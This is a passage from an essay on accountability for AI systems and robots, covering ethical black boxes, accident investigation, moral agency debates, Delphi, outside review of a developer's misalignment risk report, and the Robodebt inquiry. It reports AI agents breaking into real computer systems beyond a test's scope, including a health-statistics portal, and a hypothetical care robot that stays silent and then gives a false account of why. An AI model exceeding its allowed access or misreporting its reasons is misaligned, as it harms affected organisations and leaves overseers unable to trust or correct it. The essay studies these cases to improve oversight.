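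The best-known proposal for such a record is the "ethical black box", which Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka put forward in 2017. Charisi and colleagues also recommended it for accident investigators. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues published a draft open standard for it in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022). The box may be a device or software, and securely records the robot's sensor data, its movements and its control system's decisions.

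The usual comparison with an aircraft's flight recorder is a little misleading here because the care robot's fault took months to develop. Most crashes develop quickly, so the roughly 25 hours of data that a flight recorder typically keeps is enough. A recording of the moments before the missing alert would show the robot correctly applying a bad rule. To show where the rule came from, the recorder would have to keep every change in what the robot had learned, along with the dismissals that caused each change.

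A recorder inside the robot would not show that the nurse had too many patients either, so investigators need witnesses as well as data. In *Robot Accident Investigation*, Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) drafted a framework for investigating accidents with social robots as rigorously as air or rail accidents. They expect many more accidents with social robots, which work among people, than with factory robots, which work inside safety cages.

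The researchers then rehearsed the process in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024). Volunteers acted out an accident to someone wearing a powered frame on the upper body. Other volunteers, playing the investigators, interviewed the wearer and the witnesses, compared the testimony with the black box data, and tried to establish what had happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again. This is a sensible way to develop a procedure, but a weaker test of whether it would work on a real accident, because volunteers have no reason to lie, whereas a nurse may fear for her job and a manufacturer may fear a lawsuit.

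### From scrutable machines to scrutable agents

In *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (2023), Evans, de Moura and colleagues apply the word "scrutable" to people and organisations. They separate structural ethics, which covers the conduct of the people around a machine, from tactical ethics, which covers whether the machine's individual decisions meet the moral expectations of those affected. Suppose a coffee machine has one dose of sugar left and must give it either to its thirsty owner or to someone with dangerously low blood sugar. Structural ethics can require the manufacturer to be open about how the machine decides, but tactical ethics is needed to settle who gets the sugar.

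In a footnote, Evans and colleagues link structural ethics to Dignum's "ethics of designers" and widen its "class of scrutable agents" to include service providers and regulators. This is the most explicit statement of the extension, but they do not explain what makes an agent scrutable. For a machine, it is usually enough that people can discover its reasons, but this is not enough for a company, which may have clear reasons and refuse to discuss them.

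It therefore helps to apply three tests to each party:

1. Inspection: can an outsider find out the reasons for a decision?
2. Reply: can someone require the party to explain and defend the decision?
3. Consequences: can someone punish the party, make it pay or correct its behaviour?

The tests roughly follow the phases of accountability that Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, take from Schillemans. A party first gives information about its conduct, then debates that conduct with whoever is entitled to ask, and finally receives a judgement and perhaps a sanction. Other divisions are possible. Cranefield and Oren cite a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations, which found 113 different conceptions of it.

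They also list remedies besides punishment. An organisation can correct the error, compensate the person it harmed, or change its rules and training to prevent a repeat. The woman might care much more about having a nurse visit again than about anyone being fined. The robot could help prevent another failure, but only after somebody had updated it.

The next table applies the three tests to the care-robot case. The analysis is this report's own and assumes an investigator with legal powers to demand documents and testimony. "Provider" here means the firm that runs the AI model as a service. The EU's AI Act uses the word differently.

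| Party | Inspection | Reply | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine (the robot) | Partial: a log can show what it did, but the rule it learned may be hard to read | It can produce an explanation but has no duty to, and the explanation may be false | Easy to correct or switch off, but has nothing to lose |
| Designer (the manufacturer) | Good if its engineers wrote their reasons down | Yes, to a court or safety authority | Yes: damages, fines or a recall |
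| Provider (the model supplier) | Partial: it holds most of the evidence and may treat it as a trade secret | Yes in principle, but it may be abroad and may never have heard of the robot | Yes, but one accident may cost it very little |
| Deployer (the care company) | Good: rotas, contracts and logs are ordinary business records | Yes, to the authority, a court and its customers | Yes: damages, or the loss of its contract |
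| Regulator (the licensing authority) | Partial: it publishes decisions but may withhold the advice behind them | Yes, to a court, parliament or inquiry, usually slowly | A court can cancel the licence, but officials seldom suffer personally |

The care company is in the worst position because it is the easiest party to examine and is also easy to punish. An investigator short of time might examine only the company, even though the manufacturer's decision to let the robot learn from dismissals may have mattered more.

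The answers also depend on who is asking. The daughter has no power to demand documents, so she might get a polite letter from the care company and nothing from the model supplier. People may learn very little about a party that harmed them, even when a court can examine it.

### The argument that only people can answer

The robot's row in the table is the most disputed, because many writers deny that a machine can answer for anything. In 2018 Joanna Bryson, whose paper Dignum had placed mostly under ethics in design, argued that people make both AI systems and moral codes, so they can choose whether to build machines that count as moral agents. Bryson thinks they should not build them.

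Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, support this with an argument about penalties. Justice systems work on officials because officials care about what happens to them, including whether they are promoted or spend part of a limited life in prison. Schmitz and Bryson trace this concern partly to the human capacity to suffer, and conclude that anyone who takes part in such a system must respond reliably to penalties.

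The care robot complicates a simple version of this argument because it did respond to a penalty. Each dismissed report worked as a small punishment, which the robot learned to avoid by keeping quiet. But the manufacturer had decided which signals the robot would treat as punishments and could change them in the next update, so a court would have no reason to expect that fining the robot would have any effect. The argument still holds, but it depends more on whether a party responds reliably to penalties than on whether it can suffer. A company cannot suffer either, but a fine still affects its behaviour because its owners and managers lose money.

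Schmitz and Bryson use the term "ethics sink" for an arrangement that lets responsibility disappear where an AI system meets an organisation. They deny that AI makes such sinks inevitable. In their view, people design them, and an organisation that allows one is negligent. They set three conditions for using AI in government:

- There must be clear and just lines of accountability between people.
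- Those who work with a system must be able to verify that it functions correctly.
- The system must not weaken either the government's legitimacy or its ability to look after the state in the long term.

The conditions are good, but the account of bureaucracy behind them is less reassuring. In that account, officials accept limits on their discretion in return for security, and carry little or no blame for decisions that follow the rules. The official who licensed the care robot may be in this position, if the rules required a six-week trial and the robot passed one. Responsibility is then supposed to pass up the hierarchy to an elected politician. But if the minister blames the officials' advice and the officials cite the minister's rules, nobody answers for the decision, and the authority has an ethics sink even though no machine is in the chain of responsibility.

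Evans and colleagues deny machines moral agency for another reason, which is that computers manipulate symbols without understanding them. A computer learns nothing about real cats from an image labelled "cat". They also hold that nobody can reduce a value like dignity to a calculation. They imagine a coffee machine that decides for itself whom to serve, and always serves young men but never old women. The machine has no concept of age or sex, so it makes no moral judgement, but its behaviour still discriminates and its makers have to prevent that.

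This argument is easier to challenge than the one about penalties, because language models can now discuss at some length what dignity requires in a particular old woman's flat, and philosophers still disagree about whether the models understand what they write. The case against letting the robot answer for the missed tablet does not depend on settling that disagreement, since even a machine that understood dignity perfectly would have nothing to lose from a penalty.

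### Delphi and the missing author

Delphi, a 2021 language model, shows how a machine's moral verdict can make it hard to see the people behind it. Liwei Jiang and colleagues trained it to answer moral questions in everyday language. A user could describe a situation, and Delphi would reply that it was wrong, rude or fine. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) examined the model and its training data in *A Word on Machine Ethics*.

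The data combined five existing collections of situations and judgements, all drawn at least partly from the discussion site Reddit. Three relied heavily on a forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Paid online workers supplied many of the judgements, and those whose backgrounds were recorded were overwhelmingly white and living in the United States. Jiang and colleagues presented Delphi as a description of people's moral views. Talat and colleagues replied that a model that outputs "you shouldn't" to a user is prescribing behaviour, whatever its makers intended.

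Some of Delphi's answers were not about morality. Delphi judged it "bad" for someone with a soy allergy to drink soy milk, which is unwise but hardly immoral. It also told Mormons not to drink coffee, which is a religious rule. The verdicts all looked alike, so a user could not tell which kind of rule Delphi was applying or whose it was.

Talat and colleagues' deeper objection is that Delphi can at best reproduce the average judgement of the people in its data, which does not amount to an argument. Suppose 60 people think a robot should report a missed tablet against the patient's wishes, because her heart matters most, and 40 think it should not, because the flat is her home. A model trained on their verdicts would probably favour reporting, but its answer would include neither side's reasons nor the fact that 40 people disagreed. The patient would have nobody to argue with, because the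 60 never considered her case, the workers were doing a small paid task, and the designers could say that they had only collected other people's opinions.

Talat and colleagues conclude that Delphi lacks agency, so nobody can hold it responsible, and that moral judgements have no inherent use unless someone can hold the judge to account. The second claim goes slightly too far, because a model that predicts what most people would think could help a manufacturer notice an objection it had missed. Their criticism is much stronger if a robot acts on the prediction. A published constitution, of the kind some companies now train their models on, at least has a named organisation behind it, but that provides accountability only if somebody can make the organisation reply.

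### Can a designed agent be responsible?

Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argued in 2019 that robots could not be responsible, even if they had every ability that moral agency requires, because engineers would have given them their values. They held that an agent given its values this way is no more responsible for acting on them than someone brainwashed overnight by a manipulator.

A defender of designed agents has a strong reply to the claim that design always rules out responsibility. Nobody chooses the values they start with. Parents and teachers instil them, and people still hold adults responsible, provided that adults can examine and revise those values. On this view, being designed excuses an agent only if the design prevents it from revising its values.

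The comparison with parents does not help much with the machines that companies sell. Parents cannot reset their adult daughter's values, but a supplier can replace a machine's model at any time. While the supplier keeps this power, the machine is more like a victim of brainwashing than a grown child. The supplier can also still be questioned, which is rarely true of the people who shaped an adult's character.

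Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, sets the question of history aside. He counts behaviour as an action if it can reasonably be explained both by a mechanism and by reasons the agent can give. A mosquito's bite has only a mechanical explanation. Hooker imagines a household robot that, when asked why it has not washed the dishes, answers that its joints are rusting and that its mechanic advised it to stay away from water. If its owner can routinely have such conversations with it, he can reasonably regard it as an agent, even if he knows its program well enough to predict everything it does.

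Hooker's robot is well suited to being examined and made to answer. Hooker allows it to be corrected but does not blame it, because he thinks ethics works better without the notion of responsibility. If a robot does nothing but wreck the furniture whenever its owner goes away, the owner may lock it in a cupboard for the holidays. But he may not throw out a well-behaved robot because he wants a newer one.

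A machine can explain its behavior fluently without giving the real reasons for it. The care robot might tell the daughter that it had stayed silent out of respect for her mother's privacy, and discuss privacy sensibly for an hour, when in fact it had learned to avoid making reports that would be dismissed. It would pass as an agent in conversation, but anyone who read the log would find that its explanation was false. Hooker requires that it be reasonable to attribute the stated reasons to the machine, so he could reject the explanation once someone had read the log. Inspection is therefore a more basic test than conversation.

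Cranefield and Oren propose research on software agents that take part in accountability. Such an agent would give accounts of its conduct, demand them from others and use the results to improve. It would have to decide what information to keep in case somebody asked for an account. Cranefield and Oren expect a rational agent to work harder at any goal it must account for, to avoid sanctions. They also want the agent to be able to plead mitigating circumstances.

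They also note that people who expect to answer for their decisions become more cautious, and think that well-designed agents could avoid this. That seems optimistic, because an agent's scoring can produce the same caution without human psychology. A robot penalized more for a missed report than for an unnecessary one will report everything, as a frightened employee would.

The more promising part of the proposal is letting the robot demand accounts from people, which would have been very useful in the woman's flat. After the fifth dismissed report, the robot could have asked the nurse whether the reports were wrong or whether she was too busy to read them. If she was too busy, it could have told her manager. The robot would not need to be a moral agent to ask, and nobody would have to decide whether it deserved blame. The nurse and the care company would have a duty to reply, and they can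 be made to keep it.

### How much control an operator needs

It would be unfair to make the nurse answer for reports she could not check, which is the point of Schmitz and Bryson's condition about verification.

A care company could easily break this condition. Suppose, using invented but realistic numbers, that the nurse is responsible for 60 flats, the robot in each flat sends two reports a shift, and she needs four minutes to telephone a patient and check each report. Checking all 120 reports would take 480 minutes, her entire eight-hour shift, so she will have to dismiss most of them unread, however conscientious she is. Even with more time, she could not detect a report that the robot failed to send unless she had something else to compare with the reports, such as a weekly count of the tablets left in the dispenser.

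An operator therefore needs time, independent information and the authority to change something. An investigator who finds that the nurse had none of these should ask who decided on 60 flats. The care company could hardly claim that it too lacked control, since it chose the robots and wrote the rota.

Two sets of incidents in tests of AI models illustrate the difference control makes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when Claude models broke into other organisations' real computer systems. An outside partner had built the tests and told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The people running the tests did not know about the connection, so they did not choose the danger, but they are partly at fault because they could have checked.

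The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, chose to enable internet access when it tested Claude Mythos 5 with the usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The Institute knew about the connection and controlled it, so it has more to answer for. It answered by publishing a report on the incident in August 2026, and it no longer enables internet access as standard in such tests.

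### Outsiders examine a provider

A review from October 2026 shows how far outsiders can examine a company that provides AI models. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated as low the risk that its models might cause catastrophic harm by pursuing aims the company did not intend, which researchers call misalignment. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, checked Anthropic's argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

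The reviewers tended to agree that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They found the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. A company would not normally publish this about itself, so the review clearly added something.

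The reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report and had no access to the company's systems. That version included examples left out of the public one, which led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would therefore have overestimated the monitoring and had no way of knowing it.

Anthropic replied by commenting on a draft, and the reviewers made small changes in response. But Anthropic had agreed to the review and had the right to veto it or redact any part of it. It did neither. METR cannot impose consequences. It can publish its opinion and hope that customers, employees or governments act on it.

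Anthropic changed the terms that same month, and METR published another assessment in November.

| Examination | What METR could see | Anthropic's rights over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the risk report, 20 October | The internal version of the report | Veto and redaction, neither of them used |
| Closer access for six METR staff, announced 15 October | Internal tools and systems, almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team | No veto over METR's risk analysis |
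| Assessment of how far AI speeds up research at Anthropic, 5 November | Confidential evidence from inside the company | Redaction of non-public information, which it used heavily |

春夏冬 (2026) describes the new access in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. Outsiders who see more may still be unable to publish all of it. In its November assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, and a company with nothing to hide could reasonably redact evidence for that reason.

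Readers therefore have to trust METR instead of checking for themselves. METR makes this easier by listing, where it can, the kinds of important evidence it had to leave out. This gives the public a rough idea of how much is missing, but they still can't see the evidence itself. A government inspector with a legal right to the evidence and a duty to act on it would be a considerable improvement.

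Even so, the prospect of an outside examiner had already proved useful. Anthropic had found three of its four break-ins by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the written records of what its models had done. It missed the fourth and found it only while putting together transcripts for METR. The record of that break-in had existed since January, but nobody read it for seven months, and even a complete record is of little use until someone has a reason to read it. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious.

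### The Medicare breach

In the other recent case, an AI agent belonging to OpenAI broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

The internal agent, which lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models, was assigned to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from the portal, which Services Australia runs.

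| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address where the public can report security problems | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a weakness | 88 |
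| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security bodies know by about this date | 92 |

The agent's conduct could be examined closely enough for OpenAI to report that the agent had read program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file and read it back. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. But OpenAI held the record of the agent's actions and alone decided when to look at it and whom to tell. It found the breach while reviewing billions of test and training runs, then waited at least 29 days before emailing a public tip-off address. OpenAI could inspect the agent's conduct long before the people affected knew about the breach.

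OpenAI both designed and ran the agent, so it could not blame a separate supplier or customer. This makes the case much simpler than the care robot's, but deciding the consequences was still hard. In September, the Straits Times reported that a law enforcement response was possible (*Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system*, 2026). By November, the Australian government was planning an AI safety regulator (ABC News, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, 2026) and "significant penalties" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

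It was also considering a new offence of failing to prevent such an incident. OpenAI has said that the breach was unintentional, and many criminal laws require intention, which the company did not have in the usual sense and perhaps the agent did not either. The new offence would depend only on whether the company had taken proper precautions, so nobody would have to settle what the agent meant to do. It would also put the duty on an organisation that can be punished.

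The government examined its own part less openly. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including one to consider compulsory, time-limited reporting of AI safety incidents, but published neither the review's findings nor its report. Among the bodies that carried out the review was Services Australia, whose portal had the weakness and whose staff overlooked the first email for almost 36 hours.

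The public learned most of what it knows from emails released after an ordinary parliamentary request by Senator Fatima Payman, and less from the official review. The emails show delays on both sides, with OpenAI accounting for 83 of the 92 days and the government for the other nine.

### A royal commission examines an authority

Services Australia had earlier been the subject of such an inquiry itself, over its own automated system. From 2015 the agency, then called the Department of Human Services, ran a scheme, which became known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid benefits. It compared the incomes people had reported with their annual tax records. Where it had no fortnightly figures, it divided the year's income by 26 and assumed the person had earned the same amount every fortnight.

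In a simplified example of the fault, a student earns 1,300 dollars a fortnight for ten fortnights, then loses her job and correctly claims benefits for the remaining sixteen. Her income for the year is 13,000 dollars, or an average of 500 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above 100, the system calculates that she was overpaid 200 dollars in each of the sixteen fortnights and bills her for 3,200 dollars. She owes nothing, but has to find old payslips to prove it.

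In 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated in this way was not valid. The judge who approved a settlement in 2021 found that the government had wrongly claimed such debts from about 433,000 people. In July 2023 a royal commission, an inquiry that can compel witnesses and documents, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the law did not allow the method, and it referred several people to other bodies for possible action. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct, though it could not punish those who had already left.

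So people can examine a public authority, make it answer and impose consequences on it, but here the process took most of a decade. The missing information was the government's legal advice, which the people who received the bills did not have. The algorithm did not cause the delay, since anyone could have divided by 26 and seen the mistake, and many of those people did. If the woman's family want to know why the authority licensed the care robot, they should ask for the warnings its officials received as well as the robot's log.
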